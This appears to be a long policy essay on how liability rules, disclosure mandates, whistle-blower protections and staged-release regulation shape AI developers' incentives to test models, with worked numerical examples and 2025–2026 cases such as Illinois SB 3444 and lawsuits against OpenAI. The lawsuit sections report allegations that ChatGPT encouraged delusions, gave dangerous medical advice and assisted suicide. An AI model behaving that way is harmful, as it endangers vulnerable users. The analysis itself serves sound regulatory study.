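A uniform standard creates another problem, because a certifier sees the developer's evidence but not its prior. Suppose a firm in the example owes up to 10 if it has less than 3 nats of evidence, and nothing otherwise.

| Prior | Evidence under the flat penalty (nats) | Evidence with protection at 3 nats | Posterior at launch with protection | Expected harm per launch |
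|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 3.0 | 4.7% | 47 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 3.0 | 31% | 309 |

Without the protection, the expected harm per launch is 1.1 at every prior. The protection halves that harm for the most confident firm but greatly increases it for the others, which stop testing once they qualify. An exception for recklessness should apply to a firm that launches a product it thinks is 31 percent likely to be dangerous. But victims would have to prove what the firm believed, and evidence-based penalties were meant to make that proof unnecessary.

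California considered a law similar to the one Ball proposed. Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill, SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by certified models. By May, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill gave them only a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could rebut. That presumption may add little protection, since victims in a negligence case must usually prove carelessness anyway.

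The bill did not advance that year, and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a new version would change the type of legal protection (*Bill spotlight*, 2025). The state's Chamber of Commerce and its Consumer Attorneys both opposed one version, according to the California Legislature. The governor signed the final text on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary framework under which the state sets requirements for independent verification organizations. The office's list of what the law does includes no protection from liability.

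Other proposals require only publication. The federal RISE Act of 2025 would give developers conditional immunity for certain errors by their products. It relies partly on model cards, which describe how developers built and evaluated a model. The bill, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, requires a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers. If every developer tests too little, comparing their model cards will not reveal it.

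### The Illinois bill

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, would have protected a developer from liability for some disasters if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report summarizing its test results. The protection would have applied when a model caused or materially enabled at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human.

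The protocol had to cover the developer's testing procedures, its danger thresholds and whether it used outside testers. But the bill did not require any particular test, result or audit, and it let developers redact trade secrets and proprietary information. A developer could have qualified by promising a few weak tests and running them. A more ambitious protocol would have been riskier, because a developer that failed to follow its protocol would have lost its protection. A developer could also have skipped the protocol and the report for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

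In the economic model, this is close to a waiver that requires no evidence, and a firm facing no penalty launches without testing. Only the exception for recklessness would give it a reason to test. The bill also left ordinary liability in place for smaller accidents, so a developer might have had to pay for $900 million of damage but not for $2 billion. Ball suggests the opposite as one option, which would fully protect developers only in smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage.

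OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intentional wrongdoing involving AI would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability for AI developers, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

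By mid-May, OpenAI had disowned the liability protection. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI's representative told the state senate that the company had supported the bill for other reasons and that some people had mistaken its silence on the provision for approval. The official history, *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), lists four successive deadlines and then the bill's return to the Assignments committee on May 22 without a vote.

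Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which both companies had endorsed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

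### Can a court tell good tests from bad ones?

Poggi and Strulovici assume that after an accident the court sees the firm's exact final score, but not how the score developed. A real court would see a set of reports and have to judge how likely a dangerous model was to pass the tests they describe, because passing a test that no model ever fails is not evidence of safety.

Selective reporting can make a good test nearly worthless. With the test that 90 percent of safe models and 30 percent of dangerous ones pass, each clean result provides 1.1 nats of evidence that the model is safe. If a developer runs the test up to three times and reports only the first clean result, it will have one to report for 99.9 percent of safe models and 66 percent of dangerous ones, so the result provides only 0.4 nats. With up to ten attempts, it provides 0.03. A court that saw three such results might credit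 the developer with 3.3 nats, when they provide 1.3 if each took up to three attempts and almost none if each took up to ten. The court would need to know how many tests the developer ran, including those it didn't report. Requiring developers to register tests before running them would help.

Hindsight could instead lead a court to judge a good test inadequate. Developers owe penalties only after harm, so every case concerns a dangerous model that passed its tests. Even the good test misses 30 percent of dangerous models, but a jury that has just heard about the victims may conclude that any test that missed the danger was inadequate. If courts always did so, no developer would receive the lower penalty, and the penalty schedule would be flat again.

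In the example, wrongly refusing the waiver does less damage than wrongly granting it. If the court wrongly refuses it half the time, the waiver can still persuade the firm to collect 0.8 extra nats instead of 1.0. If the court instead always accepts good tests but also excuses a firm with sham tests half the time, a firm relying on sham tests faces an expected penalty of 5 and would launch at a posterior of 0.26 percent. The strictest standard that a waiver could then persuade it to meet is about 0.09 percent, compared with 0.040 percent if the court were never fooled. Courts should therefore be strict about what counts as a good test, even if they then refuse some firms unfairly.

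### Missing records

The schedule in Theorem 1 suggests that a firm that can't show its evidence should pay the maximum penalty. Developers would then have a reason to document their tests and keep the results. Accidental loss of records would only slightly weaken the incentive to gather evidence. If a firm had a 20 percent chance of losing its records before a trial, the amount of evidence it gathered in response to the waiver would fall by less than a tenth of a nat.

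Under negligence, where the victim usually has the burden of proof, missing records can instead help the developer. Courts can let juries assume that evidence a company deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case, but that doesn't help with a test that nobody recorded. Under the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive, as Kierans and colleagues describe it, a court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and would have presumed a breach of duty if the provider refused.

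Illinois now requires the largest developers to keep unredacted audit reports while a model is deployed and for five years afterward, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). That should be long enough for a cyberattack, which victims would probably notice quickly. It may be too short for harm that takes decades to reach a court, as lead paint did, or for a model whose weights people still use long after the developer has withdrawn it.

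## When test results can be used against the developer

In Poggi and Strulovici's model, a firm has no reason to fear a bad test result, because it can abandon the product or test further, and a court sees only the final score. A firm that gets a bad result and then enough clean ones looks the same to the court as a firm that never got a bad result. A real jury would see the bad result, the email in which an engineer reported it, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch.

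A warning from testing can hurt a firm in court if the firm releases the product anyway or if the product is already in use. If the firm abandons the product before release, there is no harm to sue over.

### Why a firm might refuse a free test

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 0.5 percent chance that its product is dangerous. Launching the product earns the firm 1, and a dangerous product does harm of 100. Before launch, the firm can run a free test that gives a warning for 70 percent of dangerous products and 10 percent of safe ones. If the firm launches a dangerous product, it expects to pay only 10, because many victims never sue. But if a jury learns that the firm ignored a warning, the jury adds punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victims, and the firm pays 100.

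Without the test, the firm launches and expects to earn 0.95. A warning from the test would raise the chance of danger to 3.4 percent. The firm would still launch if it faced damages of 10, but not if it faced damages of 100. With the higher damages, testing would lead it to abandon about one product in ten, nearly all of them safe, and its expected earnings would fall to 0.88. The firm therefore refuses the test, even though the test would be worth 0.25 to society. The threat of punitive damages makes a firm act on a warning it already has, but also gives it a reason to avoid getting one.

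The firm's suspicion has an unexpected effect if the warning would probably stay secret. Suppose a jury has only a 10 percent chance of learning of the warning, and customers will pay 0.01 more for a tested product.

| Firm's prior | What it would do after a warning | Value of the free test to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch | 0.004 |
| 0.5% | Launch | −0.022 |
| 2% | Abandon | 0.037 |

Only the firm in the middle refuses to test, because it is worried enough to fear what a jury might find but not enough to give up the product. Poggi and Strulovici's ordering doesn't cover this case, since the customers' extra payment doesn't depend on whether harm occurs.

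### What mock jurors punished

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish firms for studying risks. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a fatal car accident. The carmaker had chosen not to change the electrical system, which would have cost $40 million in total and prevented ten expected deaths. Each victim's family had already received $800,000 in compensation. The participants read standard legal instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages and, if so, how much.

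The descriptions differed in whether the company had compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives it would save. Viscusi (2015) reports the results and those of a follow-up with 206 people in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*.

| What the company did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
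| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the federal safety agency did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company ignored (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's method fared worst. Viscusi suggests that its $3 million figure served as an anchor, which jurors felt they had to exceed to send a message.

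These awards would give a carmaker a strong reason to avoid analyzing the design change. If each of the ten deaths led to compensation and the median punitive award, a company with no analysis would pay a total of $18 million, less than the $40 million cost of the change. A company with the $3 million analysis would pay $108 million, so it would save money by making the change. The cheapest option would be to do no analysis and leave the design alone.

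Viscusi sees the same pattern in real verdicts. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel tank fire burned six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 memo in which an engineer estimated that preventing such fires was worth $2.20 per new car. They said moving the tank would have cost $8.59. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

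But the memo's analysis was bad, because it valued a life at only $200,000. Viscusi estimated that a proper figure would have put the benefit of moving the tank at $77 per car, about nine times the cost. The jury may therefore have punished General Motors for a bad decision, with the memo as evidence. The verdict doesn't show that a jury would have punished the company for a careful study with a sensible conclusion.

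The experiment has also drawn criticism. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, points out that Exxon largely funded the research program behind it while fighting a punitive damages award against the company. The mock jurors in that program read brief summaries that left out much of what a defendant would argue at trial. Real juries also award punitive damages far less often than the mock jurors did. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently*, cites a study of 74 American counties that found such awards in 8.6 percent of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won. Feigenson adds that jurors may reasonably want a company to take a precaution that costs slightly more than an economist thinks it is worth.

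The size of the awards may also be out of date. An award of $10 million is more than twelve times the compensation in the experiment, and since 2003 the Supreme Court has discouraged ratios of ten or more. The experiment still matters if companies believe it. MacCoun wrote in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result should surprise nobody after the Ford Pinto controversy, when the public learned that Ford had weighed the costs and benefits of an $11 safety alteration and rejected it. Even without the experiment, the Pinto case could lead a company lawyer to advise engineers against writing memos that weigh safety against cost.

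General Motors may have learned that lesson. In 2014, it recalled millions of cars, many of them for faulty ignition switches that had caused at least 13 deaths. Viscusi found no sign in the company's 315-page report on its internal investigation that anyone had studied the costs and risks of the switch. The company had told staff to avoid words such as "defect". Viscusi attributes this culture to the earlier verdicts, but a company might also discourage talk of defects to avoid the cost of recalls.

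Viscusi proposes a safe harbor for analyses that use the government's method and the value it currently assigns to a life. A company could show such an analysis to the jury, but the victims could not introduce it. The protection would not apply if the analysis favored a safety measure and the company rejected it. AI developers have no equivalent official method for deciding whether a model is safe enough, so a court would find it harder to decide which of their tests deserved protection. Letting judges decide on punitive damages might also help. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did.

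### Secret tests and leaked results

A firm may also want to test too much if it can keep the results to itself. Lee (2026), in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, studies harm that nobody could have known about until some early customers had suffered it. The seller is strictly liable and pays compensation if the public discovers the harm. Lee finds that this gives the seller an incentive to test secretly and excessively, so that it can drop or try to fix a harmful product and make the public less likely to discover the harm. But the seller also has an incentive to test too little, because a whistle-blower could leak a bad result.

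Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a product has already done harm of 50 to its first customers. Selling it for longer would earn another 10 but, if it is dangerous, would do another 20 of harm, for which the seller would certainly pay. The early victims have a 50 percent chance of learning what harmed them if sales continue, and a 20 percent chance if the seller quietly withdraws the product. A leaked test result would tell them for certain. A free test that always gives the right answer is then worth the following amounts:

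| Situation | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| To society | 1.0 |
| To the seller, if the result stays secret | 2.5 |
| To the seller, if a bad result always leaks | −1.5 |

If the result stays secret, the test lets the seller avoid both the later harm and most of the claims from early victims. The seller gains from escaping those claims only at the victims' expense, so it would pay too much for the test. If a bad result always leaks, early victims can use it as proof, and the seller would refuse the test even for free. The two incentives happen to balance when the chance of a leak is 37.5 percent.

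Lee's first remedy is to keep strict liability but make the damages punitive and vary them with the circumstances in which victims learn the truth. In the example, the seller would owe the early victims 100 if they learned it while sales continued, 250 if they learned it after a quiet withdrawal, and 50 if they learned it from a leak. The seller would then expect to pay 50 for a dangerous product in every case, so neither hiding the harm nor a leak would change its expected payment. The test would be worth 1.0 to the seller, the same as its value to society. But to set these damages, a court would need to know the chance of discovery in each case.

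The second remedy is immunity for harm that nobody could have known about. The seller would then have no early claims to escape, so only the later harm would affect its decision, and the test would again be worth 1.0. Lee favors this option because it needs no complicated damages, but it leaves the early victims to bear their own losses.

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers could easily withdraw it quietly, because it can replace the model overnight and users may never learn which version they were using. Immunity from liability would be risky, though, because courts would have to separate dangers that no test could have revealed from those that a longer test would have found. A developer that received immunity for both would have less reason to run the longer test.

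### Compulsory disclosure

Governments could try to prevent secrecy by requiring firms to publish what they know. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2006, journal version 2012) explains why this can leave everyone with less information. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how harmful its product is, and customers can't tell whether a silent firm is ignorant or hiding bad news.

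Suppose four firms each sell a product that a customer values at 10. Each product is equally likely to do its buyer harm of 0 or 12, and the firms owe nothing for that harm. Two firms test their products, and one finds harm of 0 while the other finds harm of 12. If disclosure is voluntary, only the firm that found no harm discloses its result, and it can charge 10. The other three stay silent. Their products do harm of 8 on average, so customers will pay only 2 for each.

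| | Average revenue if the firm tests | Revenue if it does not test | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Compulsory disclosure | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Compulsory disclosure reduces the value of testing in two ways. A firm with bad results can no longer hide them and sell the product for 2. A firm that hasn't tested is better off than before, because customers now know that its silence means it has no results, and they will pay 4.

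In this simple example, testing is worth 1 to society, and compulsory disclosure gives sellers exactly the right incentive to test because each captures the customer's whole gain. Polinsky and Shavell argue that firms usually can't capture the whole gain, so compulsory disclosure is likely to lead to too little testing. In one standard case, testing is worth only half as much to the firm as to society. Voluntary disclosure partly makes up for this, but customers then never learn of bad results, so either rule may be better overall.

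The result also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, Polinsky and Shavell's conclusions stay the same, because they expect firms to take due care and owe nothing. Under strict liability, customers expect full compensation and don't care how risky the product is, so firms have no reason to hide anything and the two disclosure rules are equivalent. If customers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals, a strictly liable firm even wants to publish bad news, because customers' precautions reduce what it will owe.

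An AI developer with a liability cap could not offer full compensation for a catastrophe, so it would still have a reason to hide bad results. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can discover what a firm knows but can't make it investigate. A law that requires AI developers to publish their test results but doesn't specify any tests creates the same situation, so developers can comply while skipping the tests whose results could be most worrying.

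Regulators' fines can also discourage testing. In the model of Figueroa and colleagues, a regulator can fine a firm only with proof of harm. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, investigating can only expose the firm to a fine, so it doesn't investigate. The threat of a ban without proof of harm can restore the incentive to investigate, because the firm may then need evidence to keep its product on the market. But this works only if the fines for proven harm leave the firm some profit.

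### When records make a firm careful

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that documentation can make AI developers more diligent. It proposes 15 rules for producing evidence about AI risks. Developers would have to document their risk assessments, their plans for reducing risks and any serious incidents. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and regulators would see the full ones. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. A developer that expected this scrutiny would try to have a good record.

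Casper and colleagues accept that records have the opposite effect when nobody requires them. They quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. They conclude that developers will tend to suppress written evidence of danger unless the law makes them produce it. They base this conclusion on developers' incentives, not on measurements of what developers do.

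Their view is compatible with Viscusi's because the two views describe different rules. The next table illustrates the difference using the firm with a prior of 0.5 percent. It shows what the firm would owe for harm under four rules, and what the free test would be worth to it if courts could see every result.

| Rule | Owed if untested | Owed after a warning | Owed after a clean result | Value of the test to the firm |
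|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Extra damages for ignoring a warning | 10 | 100 | 10 | −0.07 |
| Extra damages for ignoring a warning or not testing | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.38 |
| Full harm in every case | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.25 |

Test records discourage testing when a firm that ignored a warning pays much more in damages than one that never tested, but encourage it when both pay the same. In Viscusi's experiment, most jurors would have punished the company that did no analysis, but the median award against it was a tenth of the median award against the company with the best analysis.

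It matters less who can see the records if the law penalizes firms for not testing. Under the third rule, a firm that destroys a bad test result will look untested and still owe 100, so it gains nothing by doing so. Victims don't have to find the bad result, because the firm has to produce a clean one to qualify for the lower payment. An evidence-based penalty that charges the maximum to firms with no evidence works the same way, although a firm could still run a test repeatedly and show only its best result.

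If the law doesn't punish developers for failing to learn about their models' dangers, giving regulators more access to their files makes matters worse. A regulator who could see every file would catch developers that ignored warnings, but would also give other developers a reason to keep their files empty. Letting courts compare a developer with its peers would help only if some of those peers tested thoroughly. Casper and colleagues reviewed the rules in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States in February 2025 and found that none gave courts this power.

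### Lawsuits over OpenAI's testing

The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* argue that the developer was at fault for testing too little. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself following months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI moved up the May 2024 release of GPT-4o to beat Google, and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him many times to seek help.

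The Washington Post had published a similar account of the testing in July 2024, based on interviews with people at OpenAI. OpenAI said at the time that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners.

If a court accepted that one week of testing was too short, developers would have a reason to test for longer, because they could cite a thorough evaluation in their defense. The parents would still have to show that more testing would have prevented Adam's death. That could be difficult if a longer evaluation would have focused on other dangers, such as help with weapons.

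State governments have based their cases more on what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. These allegations have not been proven. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

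Claims like these could increase the legal risk that internal test results pose to a developer. A warning in a company's files would help prove that it knew its assurances were false, whereas a company that never ran the test could say it believed them. A court could reject that defense by treating a safety assurance with no tests behind it as misleading in itself. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in adds another risk, because it concerns harm done by the testing.

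### Whistle-blowers and the October 2026 dismissals

Victims and regulators often learn about a bad result only if an employee tells them. When Casper and colleagues reviewed seven jurisdictions, they found legal protection for AI whistle-blowers only in China and the EU. In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

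California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

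These protections are narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so an employee worried about a chatbot's effect on individual teenagers would have to rely on more general laws. The law also leaves journalists and independent evaluators off its list of people who may receive a report.

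The question of who may talk to evaluators arose at OpenAI that autumn. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

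The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

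Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. Companies need some confidentiality rules, because test results can reveal trade secrets or show criminals how to misuse a model. But employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

In Lee's model, a developer that doesn't expect employees to leak bad results has less to fear from testing, so it may run more tests, but it can also hide what it finds. The evaluators, courts and insurers that are supposed to judge its testing would then see only the results it chose to show them. Protecting whistle-blowers makes results harder to hide, but it also makes developers more afraid to test, unless those that don't test are also penalized.

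## Developers who think their models safer than others do, and required testing

A developer that demands more evidence when it suspects danger, as Poggi and Strulovici proved, also demands less when it trusts its model. If that trust is mistaken, this pattern harms society, because the developer whose confidence is least justified tests least.

### What misplaced confidence costs

The numerical example has a profit of 1, a cap of 10 and a harm of 1,000. If the developer puts the chance of danger at 1 percent and society puts it at 10 percent, the developer launches after collecting 2.2 nats of evidence for safety, but society would want 9.3. The shortfall is 7.1 nats, compared with 4.7 when the two agree.

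The extra 2.4 nats come from the priors. Odds of 1 to 9 are eleven times odds of 1 to 99, and the logarithm of 11 is 2.4. With cheap tests, the shortfall formula becomes

shortfall ≈ ln[(*L* − β)/(*l* − π)] + ln(society's prior odds ÷ developer's prior odds)

Full liability removes only the first term. A developer that had to pay for the whole harm would still collect only 6.9 nats of evidence, 2.4 nats too few. Damages of about eleven times the harm would make up the difference, but a court would need to know how much the developer had underestimated the risk, and the developer would need to be able to pay.

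The next table compares four developers whose models each have a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, whatever the developers believe.

| Developer's prior | Evidence at launch, cap of 10 (nats) | Expected harm per launch, cap of 10 | Evidence at launch, full liability (nats) | Expected harm per launch, full liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 100 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 12 | 6.9 | 0.11 |
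| 10% | 4.6 | 1.1 | 9.3 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 0.13 | 11.5 | 0.001 |

If a developer underestimates the odds of danger by a factor of eleven, a launch becomes about eleven times as risky, whether or not its liability is capped. Under full liability, the risk starts so low that the mistake adds little harm, but under the cap the mistake raises the expected harm from 1.1 to 12, when a launch is worth only 1 to society.

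Mistakes in opposite directions don't cancel out. If one developer puts the risk at 1 percent and another puts it at 50 percent, their launches under the cap cause an average expected harm of about 6, more than five times what they would cause if both were right. The less worried developer would probably also launch first.

Testing doesn't settle the disagreement either. If the developer and society interpret the tests the same way, each result shifts their log-odds equally, leaving them 2.4 nats apart. When the developer launches at what it considers a 0.112 percent risk, society still puts the risk at 1.2 percent. Lower penalties for developers that tested more would help only slightly, because even waiving the penalty adds at most about one nat.

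### Are developers more optimistic than others?

People disagree widely in public about how dangerous AI is, and the disagreement is not simply between developers and everyone else. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives several examples. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the threats AI might pose to humanity. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, and Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, have dismissed such fears as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science.

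Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects serious or potentially serious problems with cybersecurity and biology in the short term. But he thinks the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". A developer can therefore take the danger seriously and still want to release early, if it believes it will learn more from users than from tests.

Some company leaders sound at least as worried as most researchers. In 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers that year, and the median estimate was 5 percent for a narrower outcome, human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The American public is less hopeful than the experts. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 17 percent of adults expected AI to have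 a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of AI experts.

In the theory, a prior is a developer's belief about one particular model before testing it, and none of these figures measures that. Someone can expect AI to become extremely dangerous and still think the next model is harmless. Executives also have reasons to understate or overstate the danger in public, since reassurance attracts customers, while warnings may attract cautious employees or support for rules that burden rivals. Developers could provide better evidence by recording the results they expect before testing each model, so that others could check whether they were usually too confident.

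Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are optimistic about their models' safety, but do not measure whether they are. One reason to expect optimism is that people who think a product is too dangerous tend not to build it. Insurers' retreat from AI also suggests that outsiders are less confident than developers, although insurers may refuse cover because they are uncertain about the risk, not because they expect large losses.

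### Learning from a limited release

Guerreiro and colleagues study a developer with a finished AI system and two periods in which to sell it. In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or do what they call beta testing, which means selling only to a limited group. The more people use the system, the better the chance of learning how much harm it does. In the second, the developer can release it to everyone or withdraw it. The harm falls on the whole population and grows with the number of users, but the developer suffers at most one person's share.

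Society and the developer start with different beliefs about the harm, and neither persuades the other. When a full release looks too risky, whoever decides chooses a number of test users equal to

κ × (αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

*N* is the number of potential users, and κ is the number of test users that makes learning certain. The exponent α, which is below 1, describes how the chance of learning rises with the number of test users. Λ is the expected gain per potential user from learning, divided by the net cost of exposing one test user. If the formula gives more than κ, the decision-maker stops at κ.

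Suppose there are 1 million potential users, and each gets a benefit of 1 per period, which the developer captures in the price. If the system is dangerous, each user causes harm of 100 to other people per period. Society puts the chance of danger at 10 percent, so it expects each test user to do harm of 10 and gain 1, a net loss of 9. Learning that the system is safe would allow a full release worth 1 million. Suppose also that a test with 100,000 users always reveals whether the system is dangerous, and a test with 25,000 reveals it half the time (α = 1/2). The next table shows what developers would choose if they had to pay for all the harm, with the results calculated from society's estimate of the danger.

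| Decision-maker's estimate of the chance of danger | Users in the first period | Chance of learning the truth | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (society's own) | 25,000 | 50% | 225,000 |
| 6% | 88,000 | 94% | 51,000 |
| 3% | 100,000 | 100% | 0 |
| Below 1% | 1,000,000 | 100% | −8,100,000 |

The more optimistic developers learn more but expose too many people. The test here is itself a small release, and society would rather accept a 50% chance of learning nothing than expose another 63,000 people. In Poggi and Strulovici's model, tests harm no one outside the firm, so a developer with a low cap always collects less evidence than society wants. In both models, an optimistic developer puts the public at risk too soon.

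### Why damages and taxes fall short

Guerreiro and colleagues first prove that making the developer pay for all the harm it causes produces the best outcome for society if everyone has the same beliefs and the developer can pay, which agrees with Shavell's benchmark. A developer that is more optimistic than society expects to pay less than society expects it to owe, so it releases too widely, as in the table.

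A regulator could instead charge a fee for each user, based on its own estimate of the harm. Compulsory insurance would work similarly if insurers set premiums by their own estimates. The developer's cost per test user would then no longer depend on its own belief about the harm. But an optimistic developer would still overestimate the chance of a good result, and so overvalue the test.

If the regulator knew each developer's beliefs, it could correct for this by charging optimists more. But if it had to rely on what developers reported, every developer would claim to be worried in order to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that when beliefs are private, no single fee per user can generally achieve the best outcome.

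They do not calculate how large the remaining error is, but in the example it is small. With a fee of 10 per test user, the developer that puts the chance of danger at 6 percent would choose about 27,000 users instead of 25,000, and society would lose less than 1 percent of the test's value. The error grows when society thinks danger is likely. If society put the chance at 90 percent and the developer put it at 50 percent, the developer would expose 25 times as many people as it should. So disagreement is a serious objection to relying on damages, but a weaker one to a fee based on the regulator's own estimate.

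The proof also covers only fees of a fixed amount per user. Guerreiro and colleagues show in an appendix that a fee could work if it took all the revenue of any developer that sold to the wrong number of people, which amounts to limiting sales through a tax.

### A limit followed by approval

The paper favors a two-stage policy. If the regulator thinks the expected harm is small, it allows a full release. Otherwise, it limits first-period users to the number society would choose, 25,000 in the example. It then uses the results from that period to decide whether the developer may sell to everyone or must withdraw the system.

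The regulator doesn't need to know what a developer believes, because the "required test" sets a maximum number of test users and every developer in the model wants at least that many. They all therefore sell to exactly 25,000 people.

Limited liability strengthens the case for this policy. In the appendix that covers it, a developer can never pay more than its revenue, which is 1 per user in the example. Under damages, it would earn 1 from each user and pay back at most 1 if the system turned out to be dangerous, so it would release to all 1 million people at once, like the earlier firm whose cap is no larger than its profit. A fee works better because it still leads to the right decision in the second period. But the fee can't exceed the 1 that each user brings in, so test users would cost the developer nothing, and it would want at least 100,000 of them. The limit of 25,000 test users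 would still work.

The appendix assumes that the developer and society agree about the danger, so Guerreiro and colleagues do not prove the result for a developer that is both optimistic and unable to pay. The result should still hold, because the limit does not depend on the developer's beliefs or money.

An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), found instead that neither approval nor required testing was enough alone, while required testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome even when developers could not pay in full. Developers in that version shared society's beliefs but also chose how novel to make their systems, and approval did not stop them from building systems that were too risky. The 2026 version starts with a system that already exists. Liability may therefore still help influence what developers build, even if approval is better at controlling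 what they release.

The policy is harder to apply to pre-release evaluation. Most of these tests expose few outsiders and cost the developer money, so a regulator would have to set a minimum amount of testing instead of a maximum number of users. Developers would then have a reason to choose the weakest tests that qualified. Guerreiro and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the results are genuine and that everyone sees them.

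A limited release may also miss rare disasters. If one user in 10 million would use a model to cause a catastrophe, a trial with 25,000 people would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including such a user. A trial with carefully chosen users, like the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview that Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example, would be even less likely to include one. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model in the second period. The best policy Guerreiro and colleagues find for that case is to allow the release if society's expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and to forbid it otherwise.

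### Whose beliefs should count?

Guerreiro and colleagues partly assume their result by judging every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, since a rule that imposes the regulator's choice will do well by that standard. But the regulator could be the one who is wrong, because the developer's confidence may reflect what it has seen in months of working with its model.

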